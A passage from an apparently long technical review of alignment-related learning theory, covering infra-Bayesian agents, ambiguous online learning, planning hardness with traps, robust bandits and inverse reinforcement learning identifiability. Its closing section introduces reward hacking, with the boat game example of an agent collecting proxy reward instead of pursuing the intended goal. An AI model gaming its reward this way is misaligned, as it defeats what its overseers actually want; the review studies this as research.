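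The restatement also leaves out a-measures, offsets and the update rule. The problems it covers don't require them, because a bandit has no lasting state, and in an MDP the agent commits to a policy for the whole episode before it begins, so it can't abandon a plan halfway through.

The stated purpose also changed. The COLT paper motivates the theory with household robots, self-driving cars and investment portfolios, and its main text mentions neither infra-Bayesianism nor alignment. None of its 27 references is a forum post. They include Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook on bandits, work by Foster and by Tian, and a paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues on reasoning under logical uncertainty, which helped inspire the prediction market. The links to alignment are clearest in the acknowledgments, which list the Machine Intelligence Research Institute among the funders.

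The new vocabulary probably made the paper easier for COLT's reviewers to judge, but it can't be the only reason they accepted it. The paper also improved on a bound that mainstream researchers had already published, which the mentor theorem could not do.

### Questions with several right answers

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) applies the same idea to prediction, with sets of labels instead of sets of distributions. Suppose a learner has to predict the next character of a file without knowing the file's syntax. In a Python file that starts with "2=", the next character has to be another "=", but many characters can follow "2==". The learner predicts a set of characters, which is correct if it contains the character that comes next and none that the syntax forbids, so the learner can't succeed by always predicting every character.

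A learner whose sets are too wide may never find out, because it never sees the full list of allowed labels. This makes some simple hypothesis classes very hard to learn. Suppose that one of 1,000 positions must always have the label 1, while the others may have 0 or 1. There are 1,000 hypotheses, one for each position that could be the fixed one, and an adversary can force 999 mistakes. If every position had exactly one correct label, a learner with 1,000 hypotheses could always keep to at most 9 mistakes.

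Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds is always either bounded, of order √N, or of order N. Classical online learning has only the first and last cases. When the number is bounded, a quantity she calls the ambiguous Littlestone dimension gives it exactly. All of this assumes that the true hypothesis is in the class.

Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, use the same kind of hypotheses but ask the learner for only one acceptable answer. In the example of the 1,000 positions, their learner can answer 1 every time without making a mistake. They chose this task because a language model needs only one good reply to a prompt. Shai Ben-David wrote *Understanding Machine Learning* with Kosoy's thesis adviser, but the paper's discussion of related work doesn't mention Kosoy. It credits Raman and colleagues,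 and *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) by Joshi and colleagues. Kosoy and these researchers therefore seem to have reached similar ideas independently.

Joshi and colleagues showed that a learner can keep its mistakes to at most log₂|H| even if it sees only one correct answer per round and never learns whether its own was right. It does this by giving more weight to the hypotheses under which its own answer would have been wrong. Pour and colleagues extend this result to infinite classes and show that it holds only if the true hypothesis is in the class. In their example with three labels and three hypotheses, each hypothesis accepts a different pair of labels. If none of the hypotheses has to be true, seeing one correct label per round leads to regret of at least T/9 after T rounds, while seeing the whole set of correct labels keeps regret below 1.6 for any T.

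This line of work is still growing. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies the version with random examples, and cites mathematical proofs and computer programs as tasks with many right answers. If each question has up to three correct answers and the learner sees only one of them, halving the permitted error can require eight times as many examples. For the same classes, a learner that sees all the correct answers needs about twice as many.

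### An implementation in 2026

Aryal and 14 colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and presented it at a workshop of the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference. Most of the team worked on the project through the mentorship programme SPAR. The agent uses the forum version of the theory, with its a-measures and offsets. They cite the 2020 posts but neither Kosoy's thesis nor the COLT paper.

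An infradistribution usually contains infinitely many a-measures, but the agent needs to store only the set's corners, just as one can describe a polygon by its vertices. The update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners. At each step, the agent calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a finite list, follows the policy with the best one, and updates the corners. In four test bandits, an agent with a single a-measure behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

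Aryal and colleagues tested agents under Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that can't be expressed as probabilities. One arm's chance of paying out was between 0.3 and 0.7, the other's was between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism could change both in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees a chance of at least 0.4. It can lose up to 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, whereas a Bayesian agent that settles on the first arm can lose up to 0.5. But the Bayesian agents had priors concentrated on single corners of the permitted range, and the researchers acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

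Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already guessed what the agent will do. A transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns $10α on average and taking both earns $(1 + 10(1 − α)), so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent found the best policy for every α, but it already knew the payoffs and α, so it had nothing to learn. Causal decision theory, which ignores the link between the choice and the prediction, recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory recommends the same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent, though for a different reason.

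The most informative test was a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in a "risky" world the better arm sometimes gives −1,000 instead. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6, the same as for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. A Bayesian agent with a prior of only 1% on risky worlds had a median regret of about 610 and a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the other two agents.

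When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, which is like choosing the worse arm of a safe world 99 times. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior had a median regret of 0.4. The infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, while the Bayesian agent's catastrophe rate was 1.5%. Worst-case reasoning thus protected the agent from a badly wrong prior but led to much higher regret when the danger was rare.

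All these problems have few outcomes, few hypotheses and no lasting state. Aryal and colleagues say their agent's regret still grows linearly, and that extending the design to continuous states or large hypothesis classes remains open.

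## Computational hardness and guarantees that hold only in the limit

Aryal and colleagues could run their agent because they gave it tiny problems. Most of the other agents described so far are further from practical use. People who call them impractical can mean that no computer could run the agent at all, that a computer could run it but not in a feasible time, or that the theorem doesn't cover any finite stretch of time.

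AIXI is uncomputable because no algorithm can find the length of the shortest program for every environment. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem about computable agents implies that a cleverer design would not help with such a broad class of environments. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for robust MDPs is computable but infeasible, because it has to search a huge hypothesis class in every round.

A different defect is that some guarantees hold only in the limit. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves such a guarantee for agents that explore by Thompson sampling, but an agent could waste its first trillion rounds and still be asymptotically optimal.

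An agent can have some of these defects and not others. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, for example, has performance guarantees only in the limit, but its safety theorem covers its whole lifetime.

### Why planning around traps is hard

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large class of problems that have resisted decades of attempts. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. In a forum note, *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, Kosoy asked whether an agent with a short list of possible MDPs could plan almost as well as the Bayes-optimal policy in polynomial time. It can do so by Thompson sampling if there are no traps, but if there are, an agent using this method eventually enters every one. A reply later showed that the problem with traps is NP-hard even if every hypothesis is deterministic.

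An example shows why. A robot moves along a one-way corridor with 60 junctions and turns left or right at each one. Each hypothesis names three turns that lead to a charger, such as "left at junction 4, right at 19 or left at 52", and any other turn leads to the next junction. Once at the charger, the robot earns a reward of 1 per round forever. If it passes the last junction, a door locks behind it and it never earns any reward.

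While the robot is in the corridor, it learns only that its turns so far have not led to the charger. It gains nothing by waiting to see what happens, so its plan is a fixed list of 60 turns. The plan is certain to succeed only if, for every hypothesis, it includes at least one of the three turns that hypothesis names. Finding such a list among about a billion billion possibilities is 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, with one hypothesis for each clause.

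Finding a nearly optimal plan is also hard. With 250 equally likely hypotheses, a plan that fails on one of them succeeds 99.6% of the time, so finding a plan less than 0.4 percentage points below the optimum is as hard as solving the puzzle. Turning at random already succeeds seven times in eight, and beating that by any fixed margin is also NP-hard in general. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) derives the same threshold for a related problem, where one fixed policy must do well on average across many MDPs.

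If the corridor led back to the start, the problem would be trivial. The robot could turn left everywhere on its first trip and right everywhere on its second, and would be sure to find the charger.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes planning with traps as NP-hard "even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses". "Small" cannot mean two or three here, because a planner for deterministic hypotheses needs to track only its current state and which hypotheses remain possible. Twenty hypotheses give about a million possible sets of remaining hypotheses per state, which is manageable, but 100 give about 10^30. Brunskill points out in *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains* that the Bayes-optimal policy is efficiently computable in many problems with a finite set of possible worlds. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision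 Processes* (2025) proves hardness with only two worlds, but under different rules, where the agent plans for the worse of the two and has to ignore its history.

A mentor also helps with computational hardness, because Kosoy's delegating agent solves only one MDP at a time and never has to compute the Bayes-optimal policy. This is feasible if the agent's list of hypotheses is short.

### The delaying trick

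A simple trick can make almost any slow learner run in polynomial time with average regret that eventually vanishes. Requiring these two properties is therefore a very weak safeguard against slow algorithms and missing rates.

Suppose a learner has to do 2^n steps of computation for a problem of size n, after which its regret over T rounds grows like √T. A modified learner acts arbitrarily for the first 2^n rounds and then does the computation. By then it has played at least as many rounds as the computation has steps, so its running time is polynomial in T. Its regret is at most about 2^n + √T, so for any fixed n its average regret per round tends to zero as T grows. But with n = 100 and a billion rounds per second, the learner would act arbitrarily for 40 trillion years.

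Requiring that the bound grow only polynomially with n doesn't exclude this learner. Its regret is also at most n·T/log₂T + √T, which is sublinear in T and contains only a factor of n. Theorists therefore ask for regret of at most

poly(n) · T^(1−α),

for some fixed α above zero. At T = 2^n the delayed learner may have lost 2^n, whereas this bound allows only a polynomial times 2^((1−α)n), which is much smaller for large n. With n = 100, α = 1/2 and the polynomial n², the learner may have lost about 10^30 when the bound allows about 10^19.

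Learning theorists have worried about such delaying tricks since Leonard Pitt described them in 1989, in work on learners that only have to be right eventually. Ryo Yoshinaka later proposed that three restrictions on a learner would together rule them out. *Difficulties in Forcing Fairness of Polynomial Time Inductive Inference* (Case and Kötzing, 2009) refuted his proposal in three settings. In one of them, the restrictions allow any amount of delay.

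### An efficient learner for linear robust bandits

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, adopt the stricter standard, which Dean Foster, Satyen Kale and Howard Karloff had used at COLT in 2016. They study robust bandits in which the arms form a ball, the outcomes form another ball, and the reward is linear in both. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm x to the average outcome y:

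Cy + Bx + d = 0.

In Kosoy's traffic-light example, one equation might relate the total number of leisure trips to the timing of the lights.

If we write each arm x and its average outcome y as a single vector (1, x, y), the vectors that satisfy the equations lie in one subspace. The learner must learn enough about this subspace to act well. Without noise, every surprising outcome would reveal a new direction in it. Because real outcomes are noisy, the learner instead keeps an ellipsoid that starts as a tiny ball and stretches as evidence arrives. The learner doesn't need to learn directions that the adversary never uses.

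The simpler of their two algorithms works in blocks of n rounds:

1. For each arm, it considers the average outcomes that lie inside the ellipsoid. If some arm has none, it plays that arm to learn about it. Otherwise, it plays the arm whose worst such outcome gives the highest reward.
2. It repeats this arm for the whole block and averages the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it stretches the ellipsoid to include it.

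Each stretch multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of stretches grows only like log n. The learner may lose up to n in a block that causes a stretch. In any other block, the outcome was one the learner had allowed for, and noise adds about 1/√n to the regret per round. Ignoring logarithms, the total regret is n + T/√n, which is smallest at about n = T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the blocks are 10,000 rounds long and the regret is on the order of 10,000.

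This algorithm wastes time by finishing the block even when an arm is obviously not behaving as expected. The better algorithm checks after every round. It replaces the ellipsoid's sharp boundary with a penalty, scaled by a factor λ, that grows with an outcome's distance from what the learner has seen. A very surprising average ends the block within a few rounds, while a slight discrepancy lets it continue. Each block adds about λ to the regret, plus 1/λ per round, and there are about log T blocks. With λ = √T, regret grows like √T up to logarithms, or about 1,000 over a million rounds. No algorithm can improve on this growth rate by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which worked from their notes.

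Choosing the arm is the difficult computation, because the learner wants the arm with the best worst case. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite each worst case as a maximum, which turns the whole task into one maximisation with quadratic constraints. Daniel Bienstock had shown how to solve such problems in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed. The shape of the sets matters so much because a ball needs only one quadratic constraint in any number of dimensions.

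The regret bound also requires that the solutions of the equations not be nearly tangent to the ball of outcomes. For example, if the solutions form a line that touches a disc of radius 1 at a single point, that point is the only allowed outcome. If the learner places the line just 0.005 too close to the centre, the line cuts the disc and allows outcomes up to 0.1 away from the true one. A small error in the equations can thus cause a much larger error in the predicted reward. Kosoy and Pathak exclude this by requiring that any solution outside the ball be at least S times as far from the ball as from the nearest allowed outcome. Their bound grows like 1/S² as S shrinks.

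### Small changes that make it intractable

The efficient algorithm depends on the details of this setting. If the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, Kosoy and Pathak prove that no polynomial-time learner can meet their standard unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. This is a serious restriction because a simplex is the natural choice when there are finitely many possible outcomes, whose probabilities must add up to one.

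If the set of arms is changed to a simplex, the problem can still be solved efficiently, because the learner needs to consider only the corners and can use a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits. But a cube of arms makes the problem NP-hard. In 40 dimensions, a cube has 80 faces and about a trillion corners. In the proof, each corner represents a way to divide the nodes of a network into two groups, and the best arm is the division with the most links between the groups. Letting the coefficients in C depend on the arm also makes the problem hard, even if both sets are balls. Kosoy's thesis allowed such equations, so its statistical guarantee covers problems that probably have no efficient learner.

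In all these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Learning can also be hard when this planning step is easy. Suppose the learner has to name ten people out of a large crowd, and the reward is the share of pairs among them who know each other. The true hypothesis is a hidden group of ten who all know each other, so anyone told the hypothesis can name that group. In every round the adversary reveals the full list of acquaintances, which is consistent with every group of ten who all know each other. To get low regret, the learner has to find such a group by itself, which is NP-hard if the size of the group can grow with the crowd.

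### Does hardness explain the lack of interest?

Learning theorists care about running time. Valiant made it part of his definition of learning, and the standard that Kosoy and Pathak use comes from mainstream work. Alignment researchers also concede that it matters. Cohen and Hutter call their agent intractable, Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for use, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists limited computation first among AIXI's problems. Anyone who wanted an algorithm they could run would have had good reason to turn to other work.

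But theorists have been much more forgiving of computational hardness in other cases. The decision-estimation coefficient became a standard tool for studying what agents can learn, although the general algorithm behind it also has to search the whole hypothesis class in every round. Theorists valued the coefficient for its statistical guarantees, because its upper and lower bounds nearly match for a very wide range of problems.

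Agnostic learning, which is still a standard textbook topic, is an even clearer case. Kosoy and Pathak call it the usual response when the truth lies outside the hypothesis class, yet they cite many natural problems in which it is computationally intractable although the realizable version is easy. The odd-or-even rules over 100 features can be learned quickly with school algebra, but only if every label is correct. If a small fraction of labels are wrong at random, nobody knows a fast method, and cryptographers have built codes that rely on this difficulty.

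Theorists have even tolerated guarantees that hold only in the limit. *Efficiency in the identification in the limit learning paradigm* surveys a 1967 definition of learning that originally had no efficiency requirement. The definition became the most widely used one in research on learning grammars, and nearly fifty years later, how best to add such a requirement was still an open problem.

Hardness can also be a reason to work on a subject. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (NeurIPS) studies an assistant that helps someone whose goal it can't see. It proves that choosing the assistant's best action is PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and then introduces a more restricted model. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) classifies the difficulty of planning across several possible worlds with hidden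 states, and finds that having more than one world makes only some versions of the problem harder.

COLT also accepted alignment papers despite their intractability, including those on the pessimistic agent and robust regret bounds. Hardness can therefore explain why people who wanted usable algorithms ignored this work, but not why theorists who study sample complexity did. For them, the lack of a rate is probably the greater obstacle, because it leaves no bound to tighten. Much of the work by Hutter's school lacks a rate, but Kosoy's mentor theorem and the results of Plaut and colleagues bound regret at finite times. If running time was the main objection, the efficient learner for linear robust bandits should attract outside theorists, but it appeared in October 2026, too recently to tell.

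## What behaviour reveals about a person's goals, and from how much data

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume the reward is given. An aligned agent also has to find out what people want, and their behaviour is one source of evidence. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner observes someone's behaviour, usually in an MDP, and infers a reward function that would explain it. Stuart Russell proposed the problem at COLT in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it.

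Some researchers use inverse reinforcement learning only to imitate an expert, for example to train a self-driving car, and any reward that leads to good driving is enough for them. Alignment researchers want to learn the person's actual goals, so that an AI can pursue them in situations where nobody has shown it what to do. This requires the reward to be identifiable, at least up to differences that don't matter.

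### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose a commuter can go straight to the office, for a reward of 4, or stop at a café on the way, for a reward of 2 at the café and 6 on reaching the office. There is no further reward after that. With a discount factor of 0.5, the café route is worth 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5, which is more than 4, so the commuter takes it.

Doubling every reward would not change the commuter's choice. Neither would adding 1 to the reward of every round, including those at the office, since this raises the value of both routes by 2. A third kind of change, potential shaping, is harder to spot. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ by

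R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With potentials of 3 for home, 10 for the café and 0 for the office, the rewards become:

| Move | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to office | 4 | 4 + 0 − 3 = 1 |
| Home to café | 2 | 2 + 5 − 3 = 4 |
| Café to office | 6 | 6 + 0 − 10 = −4 |

The café route is now worth 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the direct route is worth 1. Both are worth 3 less than before, which is the potential of the starting state, because the potentials of all later states cancel out. The commuter therefore behaves as before, although the new reward function describes someone who loves going to the café and hates leaving it for work. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

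### Separating goals from irrationality

So far the commuter has chosen well, but real people make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, presented at NeurIPS in 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all of the person's rationality and biases.

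Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards to conclude that an agent with no further assumptions can't rule out regret of at least half the worst possible.

The usual remedy would be to prefer simple explanations. But some very simple explanations of the commuter's behaviour are absurd:

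- The commuter wants nothing, and the planner always produces this behaviour.
- The commuter wants to do exactly what they do in each situation, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The commuter wants to avoid exactly those actions, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Some explanations of a person's behaviour, each made up of a planner and a reward function, need only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function reproduces the behaviour, so it already contains a description of that behaviour. Simplicity also can't settle whether the person wants an outcome or wants to avoid it. Reversing the reward in a sensible explanation and having the planner reverse it back gives the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the length.

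Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to include many such details, and people disagree about which of them count as mistakes. The argument about reversed rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which it can't get from observation alone.

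In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argues that behaviour can reveal goals after all. Her measure of agency gives high scores to simple goals that the behaviour achieves well. The goal of doing exactly what the commuter does therefore scores about zero, like the rock's goal of behaving as it does. A reversed goal also scores low, because the commuter's behaviour doesn't achieve it.

This is a good answer to the objection that nothing distinguishes the absurd explanations. But in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, favouring goals that people achieve well is itself a normative assumption. It is also least reliable where people make the most mistakes. Kosoy expects nearly exact inference only for an almost perfect agent, which would not need an assistant. She acknowledges that for anyone else, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of the AI's better planning.

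### What each kind of data leaves open

If the learner knows how people plan, one can calculate exactly what the data leave ambiguous about their goals. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022; published at ICML in 2023) does this for many kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of each.

Noisy behaviour is more informative than perfect behaviour. An optimal commuter always takes the café route, which shows only that this route is better. A "Boltzmann-rational" commuter chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β controls the noise. If β = 1, the café route has value 5 and the other route has value 4, this commuter takes the café route 73% of the time. A learner that knows β can work out from this frequency that the values differ by 1. With noise of the same form,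 comparisons between short stretches of behaviour are enough to determine the reward of every possible move.

Some of the other results are:

| What the learner observes | What it can't determine |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour in every state | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
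| The total reward of every episode | Shaping with zero potential at the start, and rewards for unreachable moves |
| Preferences between gambles over whole episodes | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, scale, and rewards for unreachable moves |

The ambiguity is often harmless. If the AI will act in the same environment, any reward inferred from Boltzmann-rational behaviour leads to the right optimal policies. If the environment changes, it can lead to the wrong ones. Suppose the café is open on exactly half of all days. One commuter gets a reward of 4 for finding it open and 0 for finding it closed. Another gets −996 for open and 1,000 for closed. Both average 2 per visit and behave identically. If the café starts opening on 51% of days, the first commuter's average rises to 2.04 and the second's falls to −17.96.

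Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the probabilities change in enough places, the data put essentially no limits on the learned reward in the new environment. This result depends on letting rewards vary with an action's outcome as well as the action itself. Observing people in several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that the learned reward transfers if the environments' transition probabilities are linearly independent, even when the data don't fully identify the reward.

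### When the model of the person is wrong

No model of human planning is exactly right, so Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (published at AAAI in 2023), asked which errors in the model a learner can tolerate and still find the right optimal policies. A learner that assumes people are perfectly optimal can tolerate none. If it instead assumes Boltzmann rationality, people may deviate from the model in any way as long as they take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A smoker who wants to quit but usually gives in doesn't meet this condition, and would still mislead the learner.

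None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, however, as the commuter example shows. With a discount factor of 0.5, the old and new rewards produced the same behaviour, so a researcher who wrongly assumes 0.9 will infer the same reward for both. But at 0.9 the old reward favours the café route, by 7.4 to 4, while the new one favours the direct route, by 1 to 0.4. An AI that plans with the inferred reward at 0.9 will therefore choose the wrong route for one of the two rewards.

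*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, ICLR 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they are opposite. It proves that however small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. For example, if the café's potential is 200 instead of 10, assuming a discount factor of 0.51 instead of 0.5 reverses the commuter's choice. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had expected a small error in the discount factor to do little damage.

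Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. Someone who very slightly prefers tea to coffee behaves almost exactly like someone with the opposite preference, yet the distance between their rewards is 1.

These are worst cases, and some are less serious than they look. The distance ignores how strong preferences are, even though mistaking a very slight preference would do the tea drinker almost no harm. In the example with a potential of 200, the commuter gets a reward of 99 for going to the café and −194 for leaving it, which is unlikely to match a real person's preferences. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such rewards might avoid some of the negative results, but a researcher would have to be sure of not excluding the true one.

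### Learning from repeated surprises

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies how many demonstrations a learner needs if the model of the person is right. In its setting, a person brings the same hidden values to many tasks, each with its own known reward, and always acts optimally for the sum of those values and the task's reward. For example, a car might get a reward for parking, while the driver also cares about not boxing in the neighbours.

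If the agent can design the tasks, it needs on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations to learn a person's hidden reward for every state to within ε. It builds a task in which the person, starting from a random state, can either stay there forever or move to a reference state worth 0. If the person stays, the hidden reward plus the task reward must be at least 0. The agent then adjusts the task reward and repeats the test, halving the range of possible values each time. Since hidden rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough for an accuracy of 0.01. The number of demonstrations doesn't depend on the number of states, because each demonstration shows what the person would do from every state.

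The known task rewards also fix the scale of the hidden reward. Only an added constant remains undetermined, and it never affects behaviour.

More realistically, the agent has no control over which tasks come up. It proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates a better policy only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake rules out about half of the ellipsoid, and the agent fits a smaller one around the rest. With d unknown values, it makes at most

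2d(d + 1)·ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes, or about 1,570 for d = 10 and ε = 0.01. Amin and colleagues also prove that some sequences of tasks force any algorithm to make on the order of d·log(1/ε) mistakes. If the person shows single trajectories instead of complete policies, their bound grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

This bound limits mistakes but doesn't ensure that the agent ever identifies the reward. If every task is the same, one demonstration is enough to prevent further mistakes, and the agent learns almost nothing about the person's other values.

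### Estimating every reward that fits

Another way to deal with ambiguity is to estimate the whole set of rewards under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) gave this problem a PAC definition in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every reward in the true set must lie within ε of some reward in the estimated set, and vice versa.

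Their learner can try any action in any state and see where it leads. For tasks with S states, A actions and H steps, they prove that the number of samples it needs grows like

H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε²,

and that sampling everything equally often achieves this rate up to logarithms. For 10 states, 2 actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and 99% confidence, their explicit formulas give a lower bound of about 15,000 samples and an upper bound of about 3.6 billion. The two bounds match in how they grow, but not in size.

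These formulas assume that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so it uses all its samples to learn how the world works. In one of the hard cases used to prove the lower bound, every action but one leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability. The exception is slightly more likely to lead to the good state, and the expert doesn't take it. The learner has to find that action to know which rewards would justify the expert's choice.

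The learner also can't tell from an accurate set which reward in it is the person's. For example, the set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because all behaviour is optimal under it. The guarantee is therefore compatible with Skalse and Abate's negative results. Metelli and colleagues list how to choose a single reward among their open questions.

Metelli and other co-authors had started this line of work in 2021 with a less demanding definition of accuracy, under which the number of samples grows like SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). In 2022, David Lindner and colleagues extended it to an agent that has to explore by acting because it can't jump to any state it chooses. Their bound grows like H⁵SA/ε², but Metelli and colleagues point out that the algorithm may find rewards that exceed any limit set in advance.

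Often a learner can't experiment and has only a fixed record of behaviour. For this case, *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) cites a bound by Zhao and colleagues on the amount of data needed, which grows like H⁴S²C/ε², where C measures how badly the record covers the relevant situations.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) returns to choosing a single reward. It estimates a noisy expert's policy from recorded behaviour, then uses least squares to select one of the rewards that fit that policy, with error bounds for a finite amount of data. The selected reward is a well-defined target for statistical estimation, but other rewards explain the behaviour equally well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) keeps the set of rewards but drops the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal.

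### When only the mentor knows the reward

In all this work the learner can study people safely. Kosoy's 2017 forum post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds traps, which are mistakes the agent can't undo. The agent never sees its reward and doesn't know the environment. It can delegate any decision to a mentor who knows both, and it learns from what the mentor does.

Kosoy proves that for any countable class of possible worlds, some agent achieves nearly all of the achievable value in the limit as the planning horizon n grows, whichever world is true. The theorem requires a mentor whose mistakes become exponentially less likely the more value they lose. The mentor's sensitivity to lost value, β, must grow faster than n^(2/3).

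The exponent comes from balancing two losses. In the proof for a finite list of worlds, the agent acts by itself if it expects to lose less than a share n^(−1/3)/β of the total value, and otherwise it delegates. Over n rounds, the losses from acting by itself add up to about n^(2/3)/β. Each delegation provides information on the order of n^(−2/3) about which world is true, so the agent delegates about n^(2/3) times. It loses about 1/β each time, so the total is again about n^(2/3)/β, which goes to zero only if β grows faster than n^(2/3).

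In Kosoy's example, one action is a trap, another earns 0 and a third earns 1. Ignoring constants, the agent delegates to the mentor about 10,000 times over a horizon of one million rounds. The mentor's probability of choosing the trap must be below e^(−10,000), but the mentor needs to prefer the third action to the second by only about 1%. A mentor with such a slight preference would earn little more than half of the available reward alone, while the agent learns to take the third action every time.

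No human is that reliable about catastrophes, and Kosoy herself called the assumption "unrealistically strong". Her later theorem for agents with a mentor requires much less of the mentor's ordinary decisions and gives a rate, but it assumes that the agent can see its reward.

### Who found the results, and who cites them

Economists had studied a version of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for more than a decade before Russell proposed it. In 1987 John Rust used a bus company's record of engine replacements to infer the costs behind its decisions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the basic theorem that behaviour determines a reward only up to a potential. It credits the theorem to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

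Alignment motivated Armstrong and Mindermann and much of Skalse's work. Skalse's co-authors on the classification included Russell and Adam Gleave of the safety nonprofit FAR AI. Amin and colleagues were reinforcement learning researchers who named AI safety as one reason for their work, while Metelli and colleagues mention the aims of understanding experts and training agents for new conditions.

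These groups do cite each other. Skalse and colleagues discuss the economists' work and the papers by Cao and Amin. Cao's paper cites Amin's, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) cites both Amin and Skalse. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists Skalse's classification alongside Rust's study of bus engines. A citation alone is weak evidence of uptake, but *Reward Compatibility* (2025), which continues the work on sample complexity, also describes what the classification achieved.

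Identifiability research probably spread more easily than Kosoy's or Hutter's work because it used ordinary MDPs and addressed a problem that other fields already recognised. The statistical papers still tend to avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming a particular planner. Metelli and colleagues assume an optimal expert, and the 2025 analysis assumes one with a specific kind of noise. The sample sizes they give for learning a person's goals therefore apply only if the researcher already understands that person's irrationality.

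## Formal results on reward hacking

A reward function rarely matches exactly what people want, whether they write it themselves or an AI infers it from their behaviour. The agent therefore trains on a proxy. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward while losing true reward. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Since 2022, several groups have tried to prove when this can happen and what prevents it.

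### When a proxy is hackable

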